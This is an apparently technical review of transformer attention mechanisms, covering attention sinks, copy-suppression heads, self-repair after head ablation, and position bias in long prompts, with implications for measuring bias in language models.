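The term "attention sink" comes from "Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks". In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the last token of a 4,096-token text often gave more than half of its attention to the first token, except in the two lowest layers. An even split would have given the first token about 0.02%. The 70-billion-parameter version had the same pattern.

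In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads that have a sink, meaning those in which the first token received an average attention weight above 0.3 in texts of 64 tokens.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
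| Llama-3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Most heads still had a sink when the text was meaningless. When the text was a single token repeated, the sinks disappeared in the Llama and Mistral models. These models use position only when comparing queries with keys, so the repeated tokens have identical vectors and the first can't stand out. GPT-2 adds position to each token's vector at the start, which keeps the first token distinct. Chat training hardly changed the share of heads with a sink in Llama-3-8B (98.9%).

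*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives much attention but contributes little. By this definition, sinks also occur at BERT's separator markers and at some punctuation marks, and models that read images can have them in both the opening text and the image.

Whatever word comes first can become the attention sink. If a prompt starts with "Emily", without a special start marker, that name may receive most of the attention because of its position. Putting "Ryan" first would then give that name the same high attention weights. Whether models make better use of information near the start of a long prompt is a separate question, which requires testing their answers.

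### When sinks form in training

Gu and colleagues also trained small Llama-style models, with about 60 million parameters, and changed one condition at a time. In the standard setup, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, and 18% of heads had one after 20,000 steps, when training ended. Sinks were weaker with low learning rates and disappeared when the training data was cut sharply. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, raised the share of heads with sinks to 41%, but even stronger decay damaged the model and removed the sinks.

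The sink's position depended on the training data. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in the second or third position of every training text, that token became the sink. When they filled the first two positions with random tokens, the sink mostly moved to the second position. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first token usually becomes the sink because all later tokens can attend to it.

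The best evidence about what causes sinks comes from changing the attention formula. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which computes each weight separately, so the weights no longer have to sum to 1. Fewer than 1% of heads then had a sink, and the model predicted text about as well. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1, sinks returned in 30% of heads. In models with a billion parameters, removing the sum-to-1 constraint reduced the proportion of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5%, with slightly worse predictions. The constraint therefore seems to be a major cause of sinks, at least in models up to that size.

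### How a sink works as a gate

Suppose an attention head links pronouns to the nouns they refer to. Most positions have no pronoun, so the head has nothing useful to move there. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this attention underload. Softmax still forces the head's attention weights to sum to one, and spreading that attention over ordinary words would add an irrelevant mixture of their values to the residual stream.

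The head can avoid this if some token has a high score and a short value vector. Gu and colleagues found that the first token in Llama-3-8B has both. Its key is short, but it gets a high score because the key points in nearly the same direction as other tokens' queries. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured five open models with one to seven billion parameters and found that the first token's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as those of other tokens in the same head.

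Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show what follows for the head's output. Let aₛ be the sink's attention weight and vₛ its value vector. The output is

z = aₛvₛ + Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

where the sum runs over all tokens except the sink. Their weights add up to 1 − aₛ, so dividing each by this total gives new shares that sum to 1:

bⱼ = aⱼ / (1 − aₛ)

If vₛ is close to zero, the first term disappears and the output becomes

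z ≈ (1 − aₛ) Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ

The shares bⱼ describe how the head divides its attention among the other tokens. The factor 1 − aₛ sets how strongly the head passes on the result. A head with a sink weight of 0.95 passes it on at 5% of full strength.

The softmax formula also shows what opens the gate:

1 − aₛ = E / (E + exp(sₛ))

Here sₛ is the sink's score, and E is the sum of exp(score) over the other tokens. A strong match with one word increases E and lowers the sink's weight, but so does adding many words with middling scores. Prompts of different lengths can therefore have different sink weights even if the head treats the words of interest in the same way.

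Some recent models have a built-in gate. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, so the weights on actual tokens sum to less than 1. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a separate gate that doesn't appear in the attention weights.

### A false preference between two prompts

Consider one attention head at the last token of two prompts that differ only in an applicant's name. The numbers are invented.

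| | Prompt with "Emily" | Prompt with "Ryan" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first token | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Weight on the name | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Weight on all other tokens | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Name's share without the first token | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In a raw comparison, the head's attention to the man's name doubles, but so does its attention to every other token after the first, including the commas. The weights change this way if the first token's score falls by 0.98 and all other scores stay the same.

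The doubling could still affect the answer, because the head passes on twice as much from every token after the first. If the head were regularly more active for men's names, it would be worth testing whether this changes the answer. The attention weights would show the extra activity, but not that the head favoured the name over the rest of the text.

Comparisons within one prompt are safer. In any single head, attention to the first token scales the weights on "grandson" and "grandfather" by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change, but the difference between them grows as the first token receives less attention.

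Very small differences in attention weight are especially easy to explain by a change in the sink's share. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the forbidden word's average weight was only about 9% higher before successes than before failures. A fall in the sink's share from 0.70 to 0.67 would be enough to produce that difference.

Sinks also distort attention entropy. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, report an average entropy of 1.21 for Llama-3.1-8B with the first token included and 2.61 without it, equivalent to attention split evenly over about three and fourteen tokens, respectively. The drop in entropy that Dangal and Shakya found between early and late layers of OPT-1.3B may therefore partly reflect a growing sink rather than a sharper focus on particular words.

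### Correcting for the sink

The simplest correction is to leave out the sink and rescale the remaining weights, as in the last row of the table. Rescaling hides how active the head is, so it is best to report the sink's weight as well.

Averaging the rescaled weights over heads can be misleading. Suppose one head gives the sink 0.98 and a name 0.015, and another gives the sink 0.20 and the name 0.20. The name's rescaled shares are 0.75 and 0.25, which average 0.50, even though the first head passes on almost nothing. Adding the weights across heads before dividing gives 0.26, which better reflects what the two heads pass on if their value vectors are similar in size.

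A text can also have several sinks, and the gate is then 1 minus their combined weight. Deleting every heavily attended comma is risky because punctuation sometimes collects information from the words before it. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* recommends looking for tokens with both a high attention weight and a short value vector.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed a second correction, which is to measure the length of each token's value vector after the head has transformed and weighted it. A sink with a large weight but a tiny vector then scores low.

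Length alone doesn't show whether two tokens reinforce or cancel each other. Cunningham and Cirone therefore add direction:

cⱼ = aⱼ × (‖uⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(uⱼ, o)

Here uⱼ is token j's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix, ‖uⱼ‖ is its length, and o is the total output. The cosine is 1 if uⱼ and o point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. These contribution weights also sum to 1, but they can be negative.

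An invented example, with single numbers in place of vectors, shows how much the three measures can differ. The output is −0.08 + 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.20.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Share by length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.80 | −0.1 | −0.08 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Name | 0.15 | +2.0 | +0.30 | 0.75 | +1.50 |
| Comma | 0.05 | −0.4 | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

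In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but made up only 14% of the output by contribution weight. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the figures were 63% and 24%.

To check whether contribution weights identify important tokens, Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by several measures and set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones to zero. They left sinks intact because removing them quickly breaks a model. In four models with seven or eight billion parameters, contribution weights gave the best ranking, followed by length-based measures and then raw attention. Among tokens after the first, attention alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution weights, and attention times direction explained 83%.

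These tests measured how well the models predicted text in general, not whether they treated groups differently. A name can contribute strongly to a layer's output without making "yes" more likely than "no". A measure better suited to studying bias is how much a token contributes to the difference between two answers' scores, as in the earlier example of a head with two tokens.

### Whether the sink does nothing

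If the sink's value vector were exactly zero, attending to it would add nothing to the head's output. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks help models avoid over-mixing. Each attention step mixes information from different tokens, and too much mixing over many layers would make their vectors hard to tell apart. Heads can limit this mixing by attending to the sink, which contributes little information.

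Work from 2026 suggests that the sink may play an active role. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink's value vector tends to point slightly against those of other tokens in all five of their models, with typical cosines between −0.1 and −0.2. Cunningham and Cirone found the same in Llama-3.1-8B, where the other tokens' value vectors also tend to point slightly towards one another. They suggest that small attention weights on many tokens add up to an unwanted contribution in this shared direction, which the sink partly cancels.

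This makes the gate formula an approximation. Suppose the sink's value vector is 0.2 times as long as the mixture of the others, and the cosine between them is −0.2. When the sink's weight falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the length of the output rises from 0.23 to 0.39, a factor of 1.7 instead of the 2 that the formula gives. The output is shortest at a sink weight of about 0.93, and it would still have a length of 0.2 if the sink received all the attention.

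Removing the sink pattern harms performance. In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) studied models that process video, audio and text. They set the largest entry of the sink's key vectors to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink. On one set of questions, accuracy fell from 54.1% to 48.6% in one model and from 51.7% to 37.8% in another. This doesn't refute the do-nothing account, because without a sink, heads that would have been inactive must attend to other tokens, which could cause the drop in accuracy.

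Changing the sink's value vector while leaving its attention weight alone is a more direct test. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the vector towards zero in Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily. When Fu, Zeng and colleagues set it to zero in all heads of Qwen3-8B, the average score over nine benchmarks fell from 70.4 to 64.1, though they called the loss negligible. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 75.4 to 50.3. The larger Qwen3-14B lost only one point on average.

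When they did this only in heads that gave the sink more than 75% of their attention on average, neither model's average score fell. So heads with a dominant sink don't seem to need its value vector, while some other heads use what the first token passes on. Those other heads may account for the damage in Cunningham and Cirone's test, which wasn't limited to heads with a dominant sink.

A high sink weight also doesn't mean that a head is unimportant. Yoo and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured accuracy on questions about video and sound. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.76 raised the total by 1.4 points, while removing one with a score of 0.78 lowered it by 3.9. A head can be almost inactive at most positions and still matter at the few where it is active, so a high average sink weight is a poor reason to exclude it from a search for bias.

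## Heads that attend to a name and make it less likely

Some attention heads lower the probability of the word they attend to most. This word can be meaningful, unlike an attention sink, and may be the name the model is about to give as its answer. Researchers have traced the effect most fully in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to".

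The sentence should end with "Mary", since John is the one giving. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this kind, and the model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The average gap between the two logits was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

### How GPT-2 small picks the name

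Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that are mainly responsible for predicting "Mary". At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. At the last token, four later heads, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), give the second "John" an average attention weight of 0.51 and pass on information that makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name mover heads then give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59 and raise its logit.

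A head can attend to a name and reduce the model's preference for it. The S-inhibition heads direct half of their attention to "John" and make "John" less likely. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which Mary was the giver, the gap went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John".

To find the heads that affect the answer directly, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. They then put one head's output from that run into the original run and held all other heads fixed. This narrowed the gap between "Mary" and "John" for the name movers, but widened it for heads 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero) and 11.10. In a normal run, these two heads therefore push the model away from the right answer, so the paper calls them negative name mover heads.

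The negative heads attend to names much as the name movers do, but they lower a name's logit instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would do to the logits if it gave a name all its attention. For name movers, the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For negative heads, it was among the five with the lowest logits 98% of the time.

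Attention weights can still be informative within a single head. In the name movers, the weight on a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how much the head raised that name's logit. But using a head's weights this way requires first establishing whether the head raises or lowers the logits of the names it attends to.

### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions, which limits the penalty for confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 (also written L10H7) on ordinary web text and found a more specific role. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

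1. Earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, here "love".
2. This prediction shapes the head's query at the last token. The query matches the key of "love", so the head attends to "love".
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The head's parameters support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When the query contains a prediction of some token, that token's own key is the best match in 95.7% of cases.

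McDougall and colleagues then measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression accounts for. They kept the head's response only to the words that the model was most strongly predicting, and only the part of that response that lowered the word's own logit. They compared the result with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

Each D is the average difference (KL divergence) between the altered model's predictions and the original ones. The share was 76.9%, and it rose to 88.1% on the text where the head mattered most. The account doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

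Copy suppression improves the model's predictions overall, because early layers often predict repeated words too strongly. In the sentence about Mary and John, it makes the right answer less likely, because the early layers had correctly predicted "Mary".

### Why this matters for measuring bias

Head 10.7 attends to a name because earlier layers already favour it. Suppose a model has to choose between two applicants and answer with a name. Across many prompts, "Emily" would tend to be more likely when such a head attends to it more, even though the attention itself makes "Emily" less likely. A researcher who only correlated attention weights with answers would wrongly conclude that the attention makes "Emily" more likely. Lowering the attention weight would reveal the mistake, because the probability of "Emily" would rise.

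Averages over heads are also unreliable when some heads copy a name and others suppress it. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains both a name mover (10.0) and a negative head (10.7), so the layer average that Adiga and colleagues use would combine them. In the following invented example, the copying head would raise a name's logit by 2.0 if it attended fully to the name, and the suppressing head would lower it by 1.5.

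| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying head's attention to the name | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Suppressing head's attention to the name | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average attention | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Combined effect on the name's logit | +0.45 | 0.00 |

Average attention to the name is higher in prompt B, but the two heads no longer support it at all.

This problem mainly affects tests in which the model answers with one of the words it attends to. If the answer is a salary or "yes", lowering the logit of "Emily" has little direct effect on that answer.

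It is also easy to describe a suppressing head's role too narrowly. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) describes a dispute about heads that help a model state a known fact when the prompt contains a false version. These heads may suppress false statements specifically, or they may suppress copying in general, including the copying of true statements from the prompt. Head 10.7 fits the second explanation, since McDougall and colleagues found that it also suppresses the continuation of repeated random tokens. Similarly, a head that makes a woman's name less likely on one set of prompts may do the same to any name the model is about to repeat. Testing this requires prompts in which the man's name is the more likely answer.

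### Suppressing heads in other models

McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied three Pythia models in more detail. In each, they chose the head whose removal most weakened the preference for the right name. All three heads attend to the repeated name ("John" in the example) and lower its logit, which helps the model here. The last two columns show the effect of replacing the head's output with an average.

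| Model | Attention to the repeated name | Direct push on its logit | Fall in the gap | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.93 | −6.22 | 2.66 | 78% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.34 | −2.10 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.53 | −7.27 | 1.59 | 99% |

As the 160-million-parameter model trained, the head's attention to the repeated name rose while the model's preference for that name fell. After 2,000 training steps, the model chose the right name only 32% of the time, and the head gave the repeated name less than 1% of its attention. A thousand steps later, as accuracy began to recover, the head gave the repeated name 85%. Putting the fully trained head's parameters into the early model raised accuracy to 69%, so the head was at least part of the reason for the recovery.

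Dahiya and Blondin also tested larger Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters. In these models too, information at the second mention of the name harmed performance early in training and helped later, but they did not establish that suppressing heads caused this. The detailed evidence for such heads therefore comes from models with at most about a billion parameters.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues also removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with three different names. They expected the model to fail, but the gap between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. The researchers identified eight of these heads, which they called backup name movers, although only four closely resembled the original name movers.

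In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a single sentence template, setting the outputs to zero instead. The gap fell from 2.57 to 2.29. The table shows how much each group of heads directly added to the gap.

| Heads | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

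The backup heads made up for less than half of the loss. The other 133 heads, which include the two negative heads, made up for a similar amount. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly in its late layers, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation to these two heads.

Removing only the eight backup heads lowered the gap by 0.30, about as little as removing only the name movers. Removing all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 that Gong and colleagues got by removing each head separately and adding up the effects. Testing one head at a time would therefore miss about half of their combined effect.

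Backup heads can also look important in an attention map even when they contribute little. In a normal run, head 10.6 puts 0.29 of its attention on "Mary" but adds only 0.07 to the gap. When the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21.

### Self-repair in larger models

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person played, and removed whole attention layers instead of single heads.

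They distinguished a layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the answer's logit, from its total effect, the amount the logit falls when the layer is removed and later layers can react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers lost an input they rely on. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. When a layer was removed, another attention layer often contributed more to the logit, and late feed-forward layers that usually lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less.

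Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model that DeepMind had trained without dropout, which showed that self-repair doesn't depend on it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text in several model families, including a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. They measured self-repair as

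self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

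Part of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from other components taking over. Before computing the logits, a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. The amount depends on the ablation method.

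More recent tests cover models with up to 8 billion parameters, though on a simpler task. In eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gong and colleagues removed the four heads that contributed most to continuing a repeated sequence. They then removed ten more heads that had become more important as a result. Performance fell 1.9 to 22 times as much as when they removed the same four heads and ten random ones. This suggests that other heads also help continue the sequence in larger models, but not that those heads were inactive before the first four were removed.

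Later layers can also counteract earlier ones in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it is probably not the same as copy suppression. The measurements cover whole layers, so they don't show how much of any one head's output survives.

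### When removing a head changes nothing

An auditor might find a head that attends more to men's names than to women's in matched résumés, remove it, and see no change in the salary gap. The head may have played no part in the gap, or other components may have compensated for its loss. To find out which, the auditor can first calculate the head's direct effect on the gap in a normal run. The auditor can then remove the head again while holding later heads at their normal outputs, so that they can't compensate. When Gong and colleagues did this with the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, the gap between "Mary" and "John" fell by a further 0.57.

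The total effect is the relevant measure for a developer who wants to reduce bias by deleting the head, because self-repair will also occur in the edited model. But it can understate the head's role in producing the bias in the original model. Rushing and Nanda think that removing heads is still a useful way to find the important ones, since a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and self-repair is rarely complete. Removal is more likely to miss heads with modest effects, and heads tested on narrow sets of prompts, where self-repair can be almost total.

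## Position in long prompts

Models often use a fact less well when it is in the middle of a long prompt, although its position shouldn't matter. Attention weights have explained this behavioural bias better than they have explained most others. In tests on open models with seven billion parameters, passages in the middle received less attention, and moving attention towards relevant passages made the answers more accurate. Other experiments show that this kind of explanation can fail when attention goes to function words or to an inserted message.

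### Accuracy by position

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a set of short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. They varied the position of that passage in the prompt and counted a response as correct if it included the right answer. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages.

| Model | Answer in 1st passage | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
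|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, in the middle of the prompt. It then scored slightly below the 56.1% it got with no passages. Claude-1.3's scores varied by only about four points with the answer's position.

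Search results usually come in order of relevance, so a model might reasonably give more weight to early passages. Liu and colleagues therefore shuffled the passages that didn't contain the answer and stated in the prompt that the order was random. Accuracy was still lowest when the answer was in the middle. Within the Llama 2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model was most accurate when the answer was near the end, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models were more accurate at both ends than in the middle.

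### Newer models

These results describe models from 2023, and later tests found a different pattern. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long prompts, placed facts at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with facts near the end of the text and worse with facts in the middle or near the start. Some, including Llama 3, still favoured the start. But in long inputs, models often found a fact more easily in the middle than at the very beginning.

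Training can also reduce the problem. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral-7B on questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, in which the necessary facts could be anywhere. The resulting model lost much less information from the middle.

The evidence on models from 2025 is less direct. Dangal and Shakya cite a 2025 report on 18 leading models, whose performance fell well before their inputs reached the official length limits. That result concerns prompt length rather than a fact's position in the prompt. Other researchers have measured how strongly each position influences the output of 2025 models, but not how accurately the models answer. The figures from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to the largest models of 2026.

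### A matching shape in attention

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) examined attention in Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, using the same kind of questions with 20 passages. For each passage, they averaged the attention weights from the end of the prompt to the passage's tokens across all heads and layers. Passages near the start and end received more attention than those in the middle. This U-shaped pattern remained when they shuffled the passages, so it did not depend on the passages' content.

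Content still made some difference. The tenth passage received more attention when it contained the answer than when it was a randomly chosen one.

Hsieh and colleagues then looked at 712 questions that Vicuna answered wrongly when the answer was in the tenth passage. They compared the words of each response with those of each passage to estimate which passage the model had used. In 74% of cases, this passage was among the half that received the most attention, compared with 50% by chance.

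This correlation alone doesn't show that attention caused the errors. The first passage might receive more attention because of its position but influence the response in another way, such as through information that earlier layers copied from it into later tokens.

### Subtracting the effect of position

To separate position from relevance, Hsieh and colleagues assumed that the two simply add up:

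attention(passage, k) = relevance(passage) + bias(k) + noise

Here k is the passage's position. They estimated the bias by moving a dummy passage through all the positions and measuring its attention in each. The dummy's relevance stays the same, so any change in its attention reflects position. Leaving out the noise, subtraction gives

attention(passage, k) − attention(dummy, k) = relevance(passage) − relevance(dummy)

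The last term is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Hsieh and colleagues call the difference on the left calibrated attention. An invented example, in arbitrary units, shows how calibrated attention can reverse a ranking.

| Position | Attention to the passage | Attention to the dummy there | Calibrated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 10th | 5 | 2 | 3 |
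| 20th | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The first passage has the most attention, but the tenth receives the most relative to its position.

If position and relevance have additive effects on attention, the difference in attention between two passages should be the same whichever position they are compared at. Hsieh and colleagues compared these differences across positions and found a rank correlation of 0.76, so additivity is a reasonable approximation.

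Calibration made attention a much better guide to relevance. When the answer was in the middle of 20 passages, raw attention ranked the right passage among the top three 21% of the time, hardly better than the 15% expected from a random order. Calibrated attention did so 68% of the time. Asking the model directly whether each passage was relevant put the right one in the top three 40% of the time.

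The same method could help compare attention to two names at different places in a prompt. Measuring attention to a neutral word placed in each position would give a baseline for each name.

### Changing attention to change the answers

Hsieh and colleagues next rescaled the attention weights in the upper 16 of the model's 32 layers. They kept the total attention on the passages constant but divided it according to calibrated attention:

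share(k) ∝ exp(calibrated attention(k) / t)

The temperature t sets how strongly attention concentrates on the highest-ranked passages. The tests used Vicuna and Tulu, another open model with seven billion parameters. Besides the Google questions, they included questions about fictional people, which the models couldn't answer from memory. The table gives accuracy with 20 passages, before and after the change.

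| Model and questions | Answer in 1st passage | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Google questions | 71.9% → 66.4% | 47.3% → 56.2% | 50.7% → 51.8% |
| Tulu, Google questions | 56.9% → 57.2% | 35.3% → 43.1% | 46.6% → 61.5% |
| Vicuna, fictional people | 53.7% → 57.8% | 43.6% → 51.2% | 60.2% → 68.8% |
| Tulu, fictional people | 80.4% → 82.2% | 60.3% → 75.2% | 95.8% → 96.1% |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 15 points when the answer was in the middle, including in tests with ten passages. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because only the attention weights changed, while the prompt and the model's parameters stayed the same, and accuracy improved where the explanation predicted. The gap between the first and tenth positions also shrank by 35% to 65%, so the intervention reduced the bias and didn't just change the answers.

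However, besides removing the effect of position, the method concentrates attention on the passages that seem most relevant. Hsieh and colleagues set t to 0.00005, so a difference of only 0.0001 in calibrated attention gives one passage 7.4 times as much attention as another. This concentration may explain why Tulu gained 15 points on Google questions with the answer in the last passage, which a U-shaped bias should already favour. Without a comparison that concentrates attention equally strongly but keeps the position bias, it is unclear how much each change contributed.

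Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2027), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, applied a similar correction at different strengths. They studied embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector for use in search. In the two models that build this vector at a special token at the start, early text has too much influence. Michail and colleagues mixed the original attention weights a with weights that gave each stretch of text the same total:

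new weight = (1 − λ) × a + λ × evened-out weight

The table gives results for gte-multilingual-base with the correction applied in the upper half of its layers. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how highly a search ranks the right passage.

| Strength λ | Relevant text at the start | Relevant text at the end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.2 | 72.2 | 14.9 |
| 0.5 | 85.0 | 74.6 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 5.2 |

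The gap shrank steadily as the correction grew, which supports a causal role for attention. But at full strength, most of the change came from worse results for text at the start. Part of this decline came from overwriting the special token's attention to itself, which acts as an attention sink. When Michail and colleagues preserved that attention, full correction gave 82.9 at the start and 76.9 at the end.

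### Explanations based on the model's design

Calibration shows that attention contributes to position bias, but not why the bias arises. One explanation is causal masking, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Information from an early token can therefore reach the end of the prompt by more routes than information from a late one. Wu and colleagues (2025) proved that in a model with only attention layers, all influence eventually concentrates on the first token as layers are added.

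Real models don't behave this way. Two theory papers from 2026 attribute the difference to the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses a simplified model in which every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The example below shows how much each of three tokens influences the last position in this model.

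| Model | 1st token | 2nd token | 3rd token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers, attention only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers, half attention and half residual stream | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

In the second row, the first token gains influence because the second and third tokens have already taken in information from it. The residual stream then increases the last token's influence, leaving the middle token with the least. Yet in every layer, the last token gives each of the three tokens exactly a third of its attention. Equal attention weights therefore don't prove that a model treats all positions alike.

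For a long text and H attention-only layers, Chowdhury derives the influence at a point x, where x runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

influence(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With three layers, this is 10.6 at 1% of the way through the text and 0.24 halfway.

Chowdhury found the predicted U-shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with random parameters. Removing the model's position encoding, which represents how far apart tokens are, barely changed the result. Ordinary training did not flatten the curve, as the ratio between the strongest and weakest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000.

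Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, studied ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B from 2025. In their theory, causal masking increases the influence of early tokens, while the residual stream and position encodings that favour nearby words increase the influence of recent ones. They estimated how much each layer relied on attention and on the residual stream, and used these estimates to predict the influence of every position. The average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory without the residual stream. When they strengthened or weakened the attention layers, influence at the start and end changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

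Both papers measured influence mainly by how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input token, which doesn't establish how well a model can find a fact. In Liu and colleagues' test, for example, the smallest Llama 2 model showed no clear advantage for answers at the start, even though it also uses causal masking. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and accuracy to future work.

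### Explanations based on training

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue in *Lost in the Middle* that the bias is an adaptation to what models must recall during training. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and another was to repeat only the last one to seven words.

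Models trained to repeat the whole list recalled nearly everything and tended to begin with the first words. Those trained to repeat the last few words recalled words near the end best. When the researchers combined the tasks, accuracy in both GPT-2 models became U-shaped. The Llama model still recalled almost every word but began its answers from either end of the list.

An older type of network that reads from left to right also favoured the start when it had to repeat the whole list, but T5, a transformer whose encoder can attend in both directions, did not. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that early words have an advantage only when the model must recall the whole text and processes it from left to right.

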